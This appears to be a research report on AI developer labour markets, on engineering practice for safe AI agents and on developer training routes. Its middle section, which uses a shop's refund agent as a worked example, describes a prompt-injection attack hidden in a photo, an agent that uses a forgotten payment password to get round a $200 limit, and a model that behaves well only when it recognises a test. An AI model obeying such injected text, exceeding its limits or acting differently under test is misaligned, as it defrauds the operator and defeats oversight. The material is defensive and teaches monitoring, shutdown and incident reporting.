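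Pay rarely jumps to its new level at once, partly because a firm that offers a newcomer $250,000 will soon have to offer its existing staff the same. The delay matters little if demand rises only once, but in a growing market demand rises again before pay has caught up. *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) proved that when demand rises steadily, the gap between pay and its new level grows towards a fixed size and lasts as long as demand keeps rising.

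Suppose demand in the example grows by 60 posts every year, and employers raise pay by $1,000 a year for every ten posts they cannot fill. The shortage settles at 100 posts, because pay then rises by $10,000 a year, which removes 40 posts and attracts 20 people, offsetting the 60 new posts. If employers raise pay by half as much for each empty post, the shortage settles at 200 posts, but pay still rises by $10,000 a year. The same growth in pay can therefore occur with a large or a small shortage, and we can tell which only by counting empty posts.

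Arrow also showed that pay rises in every related market, even those where demand has not grown, because people in one technical occupation can often do the work of another. Data scientists might earn more because some of their colleagues have left to build agents.

### What the pay figures measure

The most quoted figure on AI pay comes from PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), which draws on more than a billion job adverts. PwC, an accountancy and consulting firm, found that adverts requiring AI skills offered 62% more pay than others in 2025. According to the note under its chart, PwC split all the adverts in a sector into AI and non-AI jobs and compared the pay, although it describes the result as a comparison between similar roles. This method would compare a supermarket chain's machine-learning engineer with its cashiers. The premium is 118% in consumer markets and 16% in government,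 probably more because of the other jobs in those sectors than because of a scarcity of engineers.

The method appendix to the previous edition, PwC's *The Fearless Future* (2025), describes a comparison within the same occupation, so the rise from 57% to 62% may partly reflect a change of method. The appendix also lists the 376 "AI skills" that PwC searched for, which include servomotors, interactive kiosks and screen readers. National figures are unstable too. According to Employment Hero's *AI Skills Now Pay 34% More in the UK* (2026), PwC's British premium rose from 11% to 34.2% in a year. A change in the mix of jobs advertised is a more likely explanation than such a fast rise in the market value of the same skills.

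Even an accurately measured premium would not prove a shortage. Surgeons earn more than hospital porters whether or not hospitals are short of surgeons. A better sign is pay that rises faster than pay for comparable work. Bain & Company's *Widening talent gap threatens executives’ AI ambitions* (2025), a press release from another consultancy, reports that pay for AI skills has grown by 11% a year since 2019. As a rough comparison, advertised salaries in PwC's data rose between 2021 and 2025 by about 6% a year in jobs where AI reduces the expertise required, which PwC says include software development, and by about 8% a year in jobs where AI increases it. The periods differ and Bain gives no method, but the figures suggest that demand for AI skills has grown somewhat faster than supply.

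Pay looks different in China. According to an AI-generated summary accompanying Caixin's *China’s AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025), data from the job platform Maimai show that new AI roles offered an average of 61,764 yuan ($8,760) a month in the first ten months of 2025, and that the average had been above 60,000 yuan for three years. If pay has stayed near that level, the Chinese shortage is very unlikely to have been getting worse.

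### Adverts, hires and applicants

AI job adverts grew by 69%, compared with 9% for all adverts, according to PwC's *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026). Stanford HAI reports that 13.2% of adverts in the American information sector mentioned AI skills in 2025, up from 7.8% a year earlier, and that the share in finance and insurance rose from 3.3% to 5.3%. But many of these jobs involve using AI rather than building it. In Hong Kong, Jobsdb (2025) found that sales was among the fastest-growing sectors for AI-related adverts and that ChatGPT and Copilot were the generative AI tools employers named most often.

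The most direct test of a shortage would be whether AI jobs take longer to fill than similar technical jobs. No public data series seems to track this. That is a serious gap, because the number of job adverts does not show how many jobs went unfilled.

Comparing adverts with hires is a weaker substitute. According to LinkedIn figures in Stanford HAI's report, American AI hiring grew about 9% faster than overall hiring in 2025, far behind the growth in AI adverts. This gap would appear if employers could not fill their posts, but also if they had started to mention AI in adverts for ordinary jobs, as the Hong Kong data suggest many do.

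China has better data on applicants, which show how quickly a shortage can fade. In 2024, six of the ten hardest jobs to fill at the e-commerce company Alibaba involved AI (The Korea Times, 2024). One employer offered up to 5 million yuan ($686,000) a year for someone to lead a language-model team. In 2025, Maimai recorded more applicants than AI jobs for the first time. AI job adverts on Maimai grew by 544% in the first ten months of the year, but applications grew by 672%.

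Zhaopin, a rival platform, found that AI openings grew by only 3% in the first nine months of 2025 while the number of applicants grew by 39%, as China Daily (2025) reports. The two platforms' figures for job growth, 544% and 3%, are too far apart for either to deserve much trust, but both platforms found applicants increasing faster than jobs. Some applicants responded within weeks to the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Applications for AI jobs jumped by 69.6% in the first week of February, according to VnExpress' *China struggles to fill AI jobs as tech boom intensifies recruitment*.

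The surplus did not extend to every specialism. The Shanghai government's *AI agent talent demand surges, lifting graduate R&D pay* (2026) reports a "short-term talent shortage" after the release of OpenClaw, an AI agent, in February 2026. In the three weeks after the Spring Festival holiday, Zhaopin's adverts for work on agents were up 455% on the year before.

American job adverts mentioning "agentic AI" also rose, from 151 in 2024 to 16,541 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Hardly anyone could have had long experience of this work, because few employers had advertised it before. A shortage is almost inevitable when a skill is that new, but it need not last, since much of the work draws on ordinary software engineering.

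### What employers report

Surveys of employers give the strongest impression of scarcity. Bain found that 44% of executives regarded a lack of in-house expertise as a key barrier to using generative AI. In a 2022 survey cited in McKinsey's *How businesses can close China’s AI talent gap*, 75% of respondents in China reported difficulty hiring data scientists.

These answers are hard to interpret without knowing what the employers were offering. In the worked example, every firm that dropped a post when pay reached $250,000 could truthfully report trouble hiring. Bain asked about expertise rather than recruitment, and a company can lack expertise because it has never advertised for any.

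The wording of a survey question can also make applicants look less qualified than they are. Human Resources Director's *AI talent gap widening as demand outpaces supply* cites a LinkedIn survey in which 41% of HR staff in the Asia-Pacific region said that fewer than half of applicants met all the required and preferred qualifications. Employers don't require preferred qualifications, so some of the applicants who fell short could presumably do the job.

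The surveys show, as job adverts cannot, that many executives believe a lack of skilled people is delaying their plans. Such delays harm their companies, even where the remedy is better pay or training.

### How Bain and McKinsey forecast a gap

Bain forecasts that half of AI jobs in the United States could be unfilled by 2027, because employers will want more than 1.3 million people and fewer than 645,000 will be available. In Germany, it expects 62,000 people to be available for 190,000 to 219,000 openings, which would leave about 70% unfilled. The press release does not define an AI job or explain how Bain made its projections.

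Bain's figures for India look like a projection of steady growth in the supply of AI workers, with no visible allowance for higher pay drawing people in. Storyboard18's *AI job market to boom with 2.3 million jobs expected by 2027* (2025) gives the expected number of workers as 800,000 in 2024, 940,000 in 2025 and 1.08 million in 2026, and Bain's figure for 2027 is about 1.2 million. This is an increase of 120,000 to 140,000 each year.

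Bain says the United States would need to retrain up to 700,000 workers, roughly the size of the projected gap. It treats retraining as a remedy that companies have yet to adopt, although workers and employers already retrain routinely. Converted jobs have already helped lift CBRE's count of AI-skilled technology workers above Bain's figure for the American supply in 2027, though CBRE includes Canada and the two firms may count different people.

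In the worked example, the market ends up with 700 engineers in 700 posts. A forecaster using Bain's apparent method would count 900 posts and 600 engineers, and predict that a third of the posts would stay empty. That forecast leaves out the people whom higher pay attracts and the posts that employers drop because of it.

McKinsey, also a consultancy, predicted in May 2023 that China would want six million people skilled in building AI products by 2030, up from one million, and would be four million short. It estimated a supply of about two million, made up of graduates from Chinese and foreign universities plus "existing top-tier talent". The article recommends retraining and outsourcing as ways for companies to close the gap, so the four million is the shortfall if neither adds anybody.

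The demand figure is closer to an estimate of need than of demand. McKinsey ties it to companies racing for more than $1 trillion in potential value from AI, but companies could want that value without being willing to pay for all the engineers needed to capture it. McKinsey's *China's AI talent gap*, which presents the forecast as a chart, calls all six million "top-tier", although the longer article says only 8% of China's AI workers had advanced AI skills.

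Steady growth from one million to six million over eight years, as McKinsey projected, would mean about 25% a year, so demand should have nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025. Yet PwC found that AI job adverts in mainland China fell sharply in 2023 and in 2025 were still below their 2021 and 2022 peaks. Adverts measure new openings rather than total jobs, so the number of AI jobs could still have grown, but growth at McKinsey's rate would have required the number of new posts to rise each year.

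VnExpress still repeated the prediction in its article on the DeepSeek boom, and Yicai Global's *China's AI Talent Shortage Tops Five Million, Report Says* gives an even larger gap of more than five million. That is most of the workforce McKinsey expected China to need in 2030, so it can hardly be a count of jobs that employers are trying to fill now.

### The dispute over claimed shortages

Sceptics point out that similar forecasts have been made before. In *Falling Behind?* (2014), the demographer Michael Teitelbaum argued that the United States has repeatedly gone through cycles of alarm, boom and bust in its supply of scientists and engineers since the Second World War. Employers, universities and officials warn of a shortage, the government pays to train more people, and many of those people then graduate into a market without enough jobs for them. The people who warn of a shortage benefit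 from a larger supply, and the new graduates are the ones harmed if the warning is wrong.

Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003) tested one such alarm in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* They distinguished five meanings of "shortage", including fewer graduates than before, fewer than rival countries produce, and fewer than the nation is thought to need. They argued that only unmet demand from employers corrects itself, because it raises pay and lowers unemployment, which draws young people into the field. They found neither sign of this kind of shortage. During the 1990s, unemployment among chemists and recent doctoral graduates in mathematics and biomedicine generally rose or levelled off, while overall American unemployment fell. The pay data were poorer because they covered all PhDs together, but they showed no sign of a premium for scientists.

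Job adverts were also a misleading sign of a shortage in the 1950s. Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, an essay by a free-market economist of that period, argues that there was no general shortage of engineers, despite an enormous growth in newspaper adverts for them. It concedes that firms doing military work may have been slightly short, because the Air Force's reviews of its contractors' salaries held down pay.

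The sceptics' suspicion of motives applies to the AI market too. Keller Executive Search's *AI & Machine-Learning Talent Gap 2025* (2025) warns of a "projected 50% hiring gap", and Keller makes its money by finding candidates. Bain and McKinsey advise companies on how to respond to the gaps they predict. DataCamp, which publishes figures on the demand for AI engineers, sells courses in data skills. These firms could still be right. By the tests that Butz and colleagues used, the evidence of a shortage is stronger for AI developers than it was for scientists in the 1990s. AI developers' pay seems to have risen faster than other pay, and in most countries AI hiring has grown faster than hiring in general.

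Employers can also make a good case that the shortage is real. Offering higher pay can help one firm fill a post, but it does little for employers as a whole for at least a few years. An engineer with five years' experience takes five years to train, so a firm that raises its offer mostly hires her from another firm, which then has a post to fill. In Arrow's model, such a gap can persist as long as demand keeps growing. Some employers have also shown that they are not just holding out for cheap labour. VnExpress reports that Chinese companies were searching abroad even though foreign candidates expected higher pay.

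That argument is about experienced people, and the evidence for a shortage is strongest where employers want experience or knowledge of a new technique. Human Resources Director's *AI hiring surge forces employers to rethink workforce plans* (2026) reports DataCamp's finding that adverts for AI engineers rose by 255% in a year, while those for data analysts and data scientists rose by less than 50%. Applicants now outnumber AI jobs in China, but VnExpress cites a 2024 study by Renmin University that found a severe shortage there of top scientists and of people who combine AI with another discipline. A country can have a surplus of AI workers overall while firms compete for a few thousand people. interface's *Solving Europe’s AI Talent Equation* criticises the debate for treating AI expertise as something a worker either has or lacks.

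### Senior and junior posts

The evidence best fits a moderate shortage of AI developers for senior posts. Pay has risen, employers are searching more widely, and the supply of experienced people cannot grow quickly. The size of the shortage is unknown because nobody publishes the number of posts that stay empty, and nothing supports Bain's suggestion that half of all AI jobs will be unfilled. The specialisms in shortage will probably keep changing, as they did when employers turned to AI agents.

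There are few signs of a shortage of junior developers. In PwC's survey of chief executives, 49% expected AI to reduce their junior hiring over the next three years, compared with 12% for senior hiring. PwC also divided occupations into four groups by how much of their work AI can do, and the number of early-career job adverts has stopped growing only in the group where AI can do the most. These figures come mostly from the United States and include many jobs outside AI development, but they agree with the Chinese data on applicants and with the falling employment of young American software developers.

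Some beginners are still in demand. PwC compared adverts for the most exposed American entry-level jobs in 2019 and 2025. It found that adverts for jobs that now require several traditionally senior skills, such as managing people or projects, grew by 35%, while adverts for the rest fell by 10%. The Shanghai government's page describes well-paid openings for graduates in the agent boom. A graduate who has built a working agent may have several offers when a classmate with the same degree but no such project has none.

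The weak market for beginners could make the senior shortage last longer. Butz and colleagues expected a shortage to correct itself as young people saw good prospects and trained for the work, but becoming a senior engineer also takes years on the job. If employers want people with five years' experience in 2031, somebody needs to hire beginners in 2026. Each firm would rather another firm hired them, since a trained engineer can leave. Gartner, a research firm cited by Human Resources Director, has warned that companies that cut early-career jobs may depend more on hiring experienced people from outside.

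## What must an engineer be able to do to build AI safely?

A count of developers does not show how many can build a system that rarely fails and does little harm when it does. Most of the skills this requires are older than today's AI.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its edition for generative AI, groups the general duties under the verbs govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, a company should decide who answers for a system, work out what could go wrong, test how often it does, and act on the results. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST produced with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gives more specific advice for AI agents in ten voluntary practices. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very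 capable agents, but the agencies add that it may also suit companies that use them.

Suppose an online clothes shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent will read a customer's message, look up the order, decide whether the returns policy allows a refund and, if it does, pay it. The shop expects the agent to make 100,000 of these decisions a week.

### Designing the refund agent

The engineer starts by listing what could go wrong. The agent could pay the wrong customer, pay twice for one parcel, refuse a refund that the law requires, or reveal one customer's address to another. She can use NIST's list of twelve risks as a checklist. Confident false statements, leaks of personal data and over-reliance by staff apply to this agent, but help with chemical weapons does not. She then ranks the hazards by NIST's measure of risk, which combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences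 would be. A double refund might lose $30, but a trick for claiming money on parcels that never existed could lose far more if somebody posts it on a forum and thousands of people try it. The refund clerks know more than she does about how customers cheat, so she also needs to know how to interview them.

Next she limits what the agent may do. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend "least privilege", which means giving an agent access only to what its task requires. The refund agent needs to read orders and request payments, but it never needs to edit an order or change a customer's card details. She puts a small ordinary program between the agent and the payment system. The program rejects any refund that exceeds the price paid, goes to a different card or repeats an earlier refund, and it sends anything above $200 to a clerk. Pan and colleagues found similar arrangements among the 20 teams they interviewed.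 Some agents could only read data, some worked through software that hid the live system from them, and some had the same access rights as the employee using them.

These limits belong in ordinary code because a customer can sometimes talk a model out of its instructions. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for language models that can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the rule. The $200 limit meets that condition because a computer only has to compare two numbers. Nobody has such an algorithm for "never mislead the customer", so any filter for that rule will probably let some bad replies through, block some good ones, or both. The proof does not show how often this happens, and an imperfect filter can still be useful. An engineer who can turn a vague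 rule into one that ordinary code can check removes a class of failures.

Then she checks the data. If the delivery dates in the order system are a day late, the agent will accept returns after the deadline. It will apply old rules if the shop changed its returns policy in March and the agent still has the February version. Past refunds make good test cases, but only after somebody has removed the clerks' mistakes. She also has to decide which personal details the model needs. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of agents in use or on trial retrieved confidential data.

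To write an evaluation, she collects past requests and asks experienced clerks to mark the right outcome for each. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed built their tests similarly, starting with a small set of questions and agreed answers and adding real interactions as experts reviewed them. Some used a second model to grade the agent's replies. Every team that did so also used people, and two described sending the low-confidence grades to experts and checking a random sample of the rest, which matters because a grading model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Attempts to get a grade from a model can also fail. In tests for *SAGE* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for high-impact AI, only 449 of 1,588 attempts succeeded.

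A colleague who did not build the agent should then attack it, which is called red-teaming. For example, he might send a photo of a torn shirt with an instruction to approve the claim written in tiny text in the corner. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports from interviews with red-teamers that their training shaped how they understood the task. Some saw it as a search problem and judged their work by the success rate and variety of their attacks. A tester with that outlook could find many ways to steal from the shop but miss that the agent is rude to bereaved customers. A shop therefore benefits from testers with different backgrounds. The terminology is still unsettled. NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents in November and is taking comments until 18 December.

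Securing the agent means fixing the vulnerabilities that the attacks exposed. Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, advises engineers to separate an agent's instructions from all outside text and to treat that text as untrusted. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise engineers to expect the agent itself to find and exploit weaknesses, a precaution that ordinary software rarely requires. For example, a conventional program will ignore a payment password left in a settings file, but an agent that cannot finish a refund any other way might use it.

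### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the agent handles 300 test requests without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

An engineer whose agent completes 300 trials without a mistake has fair grounds for believing that it fails less than about 1% of the time, because an agent with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. If the agent makes 100,000 decisions a week, a 1% failure rate still means about 1,000 failures a week. The true number may be far lower, but the engineer cannot tell from this test. An agent that fails once in every 1,000 decisions, or 100 times a week, would get through 300 trials without a mistake 74% of the time.

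Larger tests help, but they soon become impractical. When no trial fails, the bound is about three divided by the number of trials, so it takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the agent fails at most ten times a week. Showing that it fails at most once a week takes about 300,000, which is three weeks of the shop's real traffic, and somebody has to check every answer. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the engineer fixes that fault, she needs new requests for the next test, because she has adjusted the agent to the original 300 and passing them all would no longer support the 1% bound.

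She also has to make sure the trials are independent. If she produced the 300 requests by rewording 30 old complaints, and the agent treats every version of a complaint alike, she has effectively run only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 9.5%.

Even 300 independent trials reveal little about requests that the test left out. Pan and colleagues use a standard engineering definition of reliability, the probability of running without failure for a specified period "in a specified environment". Suppose every test request concerned a single item, while 5% of real requests concern bundles sold at a discount, and the agent gets all of those wrong. It could get a perfect test score and still fail 5,000 times a week. The environment can also change after launch. The shop might start selling abroad, or the company that supplies the model might replace it with a newer version. Pan and colleagues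 found that new versions can break working agents, so some teams keep old models running beside the new ones.

As with the hospital's scheduling assistant, the result is also worthless if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Invented names, round sums and customers with no order history could give the test away, and more trials of the same kind would only measure the careful behaviour again. The engineer can make the test harder to recognise by replaying real requests, or by running the agent alongside the clerks and recording its decisions without making any payments. But neither method rules the problem out, so she has to keep checking the agent once it is handling real money.

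### Running the refund agent

The shop could pay clerks to recheck 1,000 randomly chosen decisions a week. If the agent fails once in every 1,000 decisions on average, the first week's sample has a 63% chance of containing at least one failure, and four weeks of samples have a 98% chance. The sample has to be random rather than drawn from complaints, because customers whom the agent wrongly refuses will write in, but most of those it overpays will not. A weekly sample is too slow to catch a trick that spreads in an afternoon, so the engineer also sets an alarm for sudden jumps in the total paid out. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend securing the monitors. At a minimum, the agent should not be able to edit its own log.

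Switching the agent off takes more planning than it seems to. The agencies recommend building ways to block or stop an agent quickly, and running drills. In a drill, the shop would soon have to decide who handles refunds while the agent is off. If a clerk can decide 100 cases a day, or 500 a week, the shop would need 200 clerks to replace the agent. If it has dismissed its clerks, it would find it hard to switch the agent off because nobody would be there to handle the refunds. The engineer can add less drastic controls, such as a setting that stops only refunds above $50, or a one-day delay before each payment that gives the shop time to cancel a bad batch.

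To report an incident, an engineer must first classify it. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits on its task, such as unauthorised financial transactions. If the refund agent found the forgotten password and used it to get round the $200 limit, that would be a control incident. If a thief's hidden text made it pay, the agencies would not treat the payment as a control incident in itself, because the agent was following an attacker's instructions. The two cases require different repairs, so the engineer needs logs that let her tell them apart. The agencies also want organisations to set criteria for near-misses, such as an attempt to use the password that failed only because the password had expired. They recommend that, after an incident, organisations coordinate with the people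 affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

### Lessons from aircraft, cars and medical devices

Aviation engineers have long known that testing cannot prove a very low failure rate. Regulators expect system failures that would bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the calculation above, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of flawless flying. Engineers instead study how each part can fail, work out which combinations of failures would be fatal, and add back-ups.

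Car engineers' hazard analysis carries over to AI almost unchanged. They rate a hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still keep control. For the refund agent, the equivalents are how much a mistake costs, how often such requests arrive and whether a clerk could reverse the payment. Incident reporting carries over too. Pilots can report near-misses confidentially, and makers of medical devices generally have to report deaths and serious injuries to a regulator.

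Independent checks are just as useful for AI but much less common. An airliner cannot carry passengers until an aviation authority approves its design, whereas the shop can usually launch its agent without anyone else's approval. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend working with independent auditors and evaluators, but only as a voluntary practice.

A full specification of correct behaviour does not carry over from older fields of engineering. The engineers of an insulin pump can write down the range of safe doses for each setting and check the software against it, but nobody can write down the right response to every message a customer might send. Two experienced clerks may disagree about whether to refund a shirt that is a slightly different blue from its photo. The engineer can therefore measure how often the agent agrees with good clerks, but she cannot prove that it is correct. Pan and colleagues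 found that even this feedback can be slow. Builders of insurance agents learned of mistakes through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Coding agents were a rare exception because a computer can run and test their code. The contrast with older fields is not absolute, since self-driving cars also have to cope with situations that nobody listed in advance.

Back-ups also work less well, because a second copy of the same model, set to check the first, will tend to make the same mistakes. NIST warns that when many organisations rely on one algorithm, their failures can occur together. A better check on the refund agent is something of a different kind, such as a clerk or a fixed rule in code.

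Few organisations want to replace the older methods. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a NIST consultation. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of building a new regime. Amazon and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in avoiding new rules, took this position, but so did Georgetown's CSET. NIST had by then started work on standards for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

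### How far engineers do this work

Teams that build agents seem better at limiting them than at measuring their performance. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers. They instead compared versions on live users, asked for feedback and watched the running system. One reason was the time needed to build a test set, as two teams in regulated fields had spent months collecting and labelling data. The survey's figure of 74% for human checking comes from only 31 respondents, so it is a rough guide at best.

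Security received less attention than correctness. The interviewed teams mostly treated it as a by-product of restrictive design. That is reasonable for an agent that can only read data and serves the company's own staff, but less so for the refund agent, which pays money to strangers. When survey respondents named their top priority, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance.

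Employers may not be asking for the missing skills. In *The tech skills AI engineers need*, Wheeler (2026) says that when hiring at Gainwell, a company that works in health care, he looks for people who can connect models to products, compare false positives with false negatives, and set up an agent's tools in a sealed-off environment. He adds that good tests for agents are particularly hard to build. He does not mention attacking a system, shutting it down or reporting incidents. This is one employer's list of technical skills, but organisations also seem poorly prepared for those three tasks.

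IQT's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a presentation by the investment firm In-Q-Tel, says, "Few organizations are prepared to respond to AI failures." IQT was promoting its own guidebook, so its claim is not conclusive on its own, but a NIST workshop in May with more than 400 participants also discussed gaps in preparedness. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) (SI, for "super intelligence", is the American government's current term for AI) lists future work that includes clarifying the responsibilities of the companies that develop models, the companies that deploy them and the people who use them. In the refund example, the shop and its model supplier could each assume that the other was watching for misuse.

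### Lack of skill, time, authority or incentive

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what holds engineers back. It reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. "Responsible AI" covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. More than 120 of the studies found that people lacked knowledge or training, and more than 120 found that companies gave this work lower priority than building products, so at least 80 found both. The interview studies had 27 participants on average and the surveys about 200. Only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia, so the results mainly describe Western companies.

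Some of the evidence that engineers lack skill is strong because researchers directly observed the mistakes, which more time alone would not have corrected. In one study that Deng and colleagues describe, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and explained away a model's suspicious behaviour. In another, participants tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column that recorded sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data.

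Some practitioners could have analysed their systems for bias more deeply but lacked the time. They told researchers that product teams set their deadlines and budgets, so they made only superficial checks. Companies also assigned software engineers to core development first, which left few people for testing. Small companies struggled most because they were trying to survive, even though their staff often recognised that the checks mattered.

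Authority and incentives are a matter for managers. People who argued for safeguards often met resistance from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch, and some of their colleagues chose projects with more resources. But Deng and colleagues report that some companies now count good documentation in performance targets, which has kept people at a tedious task. Customer demand and regulation have led other companies to pay for the work.

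Two newer studies help separate these causes. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) examined developers who use AI coding assistants. Without formal guidance, some invented their own safeguards, such as restricting the assistant's permissions or reviewing its changes one at a time. These safeguards worked where developers applied them, but the less experienced participants mostly had none, which points to a lack of skill. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) found a different pattern among staff who monitor company networks for intruders. Nearly all of them recommended having a language model look up answers in trusted documents to reduce fabrication, but only one reported doing so. Some advised hosting models in-house to prevent data leaks but used commercial cloud services themselves. These staff knew which safeguards they wanted, so ignorance cannot fully explain why they didn't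 use them, though they may have lacked the skill to build them.

The same omission can have any of these causes. If the shop launches its agent without a weekly random check, a course would help only if the engineer had not realised that overpaid customers stay silent. She may instead have known this but had only two days left before the launch, no power to assign clerks to the task, or a manager whose bonus depended on cutting staff costs.

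Deng and colleagues call the lack of organisational support perhaps the most salient challenge, although several of the surveys they reviewed ranked lack of knowledge first. Most of this evidence is self-reported, and people may find it easier to blame their employer than their own training. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, so we don't know how much more safety work the same engineers would do with better training or more time. The two problems probably make each other worse, since an engineer who never has time to test an agent properly does not learn how.

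An engineer's lack of authority is most dangerous once a system is running. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* argues that accountable people need the information, time and authority to challenge a system's results and suspend its use. If refunds triple on a Saturday night, the engineer on call may see the alarm, understand the cause and know how to suspend the system, but she also needs the authority to do it without waiting until Monday.

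## How do people train as AI developers, and does the training cover safety?

The engineer who looks after the shop's refund agent might have a computing degree, a few months at a bootcamp or ten years of ordinary programming experience. Any of these routes can lead to work on AI, but few seem to require practice in attacking, monitoring or shutting down an agent.

### The main routes into AI jobs

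Prices differ widely between countries, so the costs in the table are only typical.

| Route | Length | Cost to the student | Entry requirement | Common jobs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree in computing or AI | Three to four years | Almost nothing at some European public universities, over $40,000 a year at many private American ones | School-leaving qualification, usually with mathematics | Software developer, data engineer, application developer |
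| Master's degree | One to two years | Under $10,000 for the cheapest American online degrees, several times that on campus | Bachelor's degree, usually technical | Data scientist, machine-learning engineer |
| Doctorate | Three to six years | Often none, because the university pays a stipend | Strong degree and some research | Research scientist |
| Bootcamp | Three to six months | Several thousand dollars or more | Often only basic programming | Junior developer, data analyst |
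| Online course | Weeks to months | Free to a few hundred dollars | Often some programming | Mostly an addition to another qualification |
| Retraining at work | Weeks to months | Usually none | A technical job | Application developer, machine-learning engineer |

Computing degrees are the largest formal route. In autumn 2025, American four-year colleges had about 606,000 undergraduates in computer and information science, and another 190,000 students were pursuing graduate degrees, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). Many of these students will write ordinary software rather than build AI.

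Degrees in AI itself were rare until recently. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, cite a Stanford report that found only 104 graduates with an American bachelor's degree in AI as of 2023. They searched the websites of 569 American institutions and found 73 AI majors in April 2026, up from 62 at the end of January, along with 89 minors.

AI degrees vary widely in how much AI they require. Majors require between 3 and 42 credits of AI courses, out of the 120 credits in a typical American degree. The average is 18 credits, or about six courses, while minors require about two courses. Some colleges aim their minors at students from other subjects. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes a psychology student who is taking one to stand out when she applies to graduate school. Two courses would prepare her to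 work with developers, but she would probably need more training to become one.

Doctorates lead mainly to research. In the AI Index data, 42% of the American authors and inventors hold a PhD. There seems to be no comparable figure for the ordinary engineers who make up most of CSET's count.

Enrolment in online courses is a poor measure of the supply of developers. Millions have signed up for the machine-learning course that Andrew Ng first offered from Stanford in 2011, but most people who start a free course never finish it. Self-taught programmers can still find work. Wheeler, the hiring manager at Gainwell, is happy to employ them, and says independent projects count for a lot because few applicants have a good portfolio. He estimates that one such project, a demonstration system for processing documents, costs well under a dollar in model fees.

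Retraining is probably the largest route into AI work. CBRE's count of AI-skilled technology workers grew by about 233,000 in a year. The departments that answered the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of university computing, awarded about 75,000 degrees at all levels. The survey leaves out many colleges, but even if there were twice as many graduates and they all went into AI, they could not account for the increase. Retraining probably explains most of the remaining growth, though some people may only have reworded their profiles.

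National programmes mostly pay for more places on these routes. The IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian government launched in 2024, provides for training more than 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral candidates, according to Interface. That total of roughly 13,500 is equal to 7% of the AI professionals Interface counts in Bengaluru. A training institute in the Indian state of Telangana aims to train 250,000 AI engineers, which would be more than Bengaluru has now. Dubai's One Million Prompters scheme has a larger target, but it teaches people to use AI rather than develop it.

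### Why training lags behind the work

A student who began a four-year degree in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, graduated in 2026, when employers wanted people who could build agents. Muzny and colleagues report that a university may need one to two years to approve a new degree, so its first graduates appear five or six years after somebody proposes it. Perhaps for this reason, the most common AI programme in their data is the concentration, a set of AI courses within an existing degree.

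Claims that investment in AI education has produced rapid gains deserve some suspicion. Interface found that the share of Finland's AI professionals with a Finnish first degree rose from 50.2% to 59.1% between its 2024 and 2025 snapshots, and it credits investment in European AI education with gains "within a short time frame". But a degree that opened in 2024 could not have produced any graduates by September 2025. Older Finnish programmes may have helped, but the share could also have risen because foreign-trained staff left or the sample of profiles changed.

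Because of the same delay, degree counts do not yet reflect a fall in new computer science students. The Computing Research Association found that bachelor's degrees in computing rose by 11.9% in 2025, to 45,932, because unusually large groups of students had started four or five years earlier. But the number of new undergraduates in computer science, the largest computing subject, fell by 12.9%. New undergraduates across all computing subjects rose by 1.2%, so some students may have chosen data science or AI instead, although the two figures come from different sets of departments.

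Master's programmes have shrunk fastest, with total enrolment falling by about a quarter in a year. The association attributes the fall to lower admissions, the graduation of earlier large classes and visa problems. Because a master's degree is short, employers who recruit machine-learning engineers from these programmes will notice the decline first.

Computing enrolment continued to fall this autumn, by 12.4% at four-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). After the 8.1% fall in 2025, four-year colleges have lost nearly a fifth of their computing undergraduates in two years. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its final year and 34 in the year below, MarketWatch (2026) reports.

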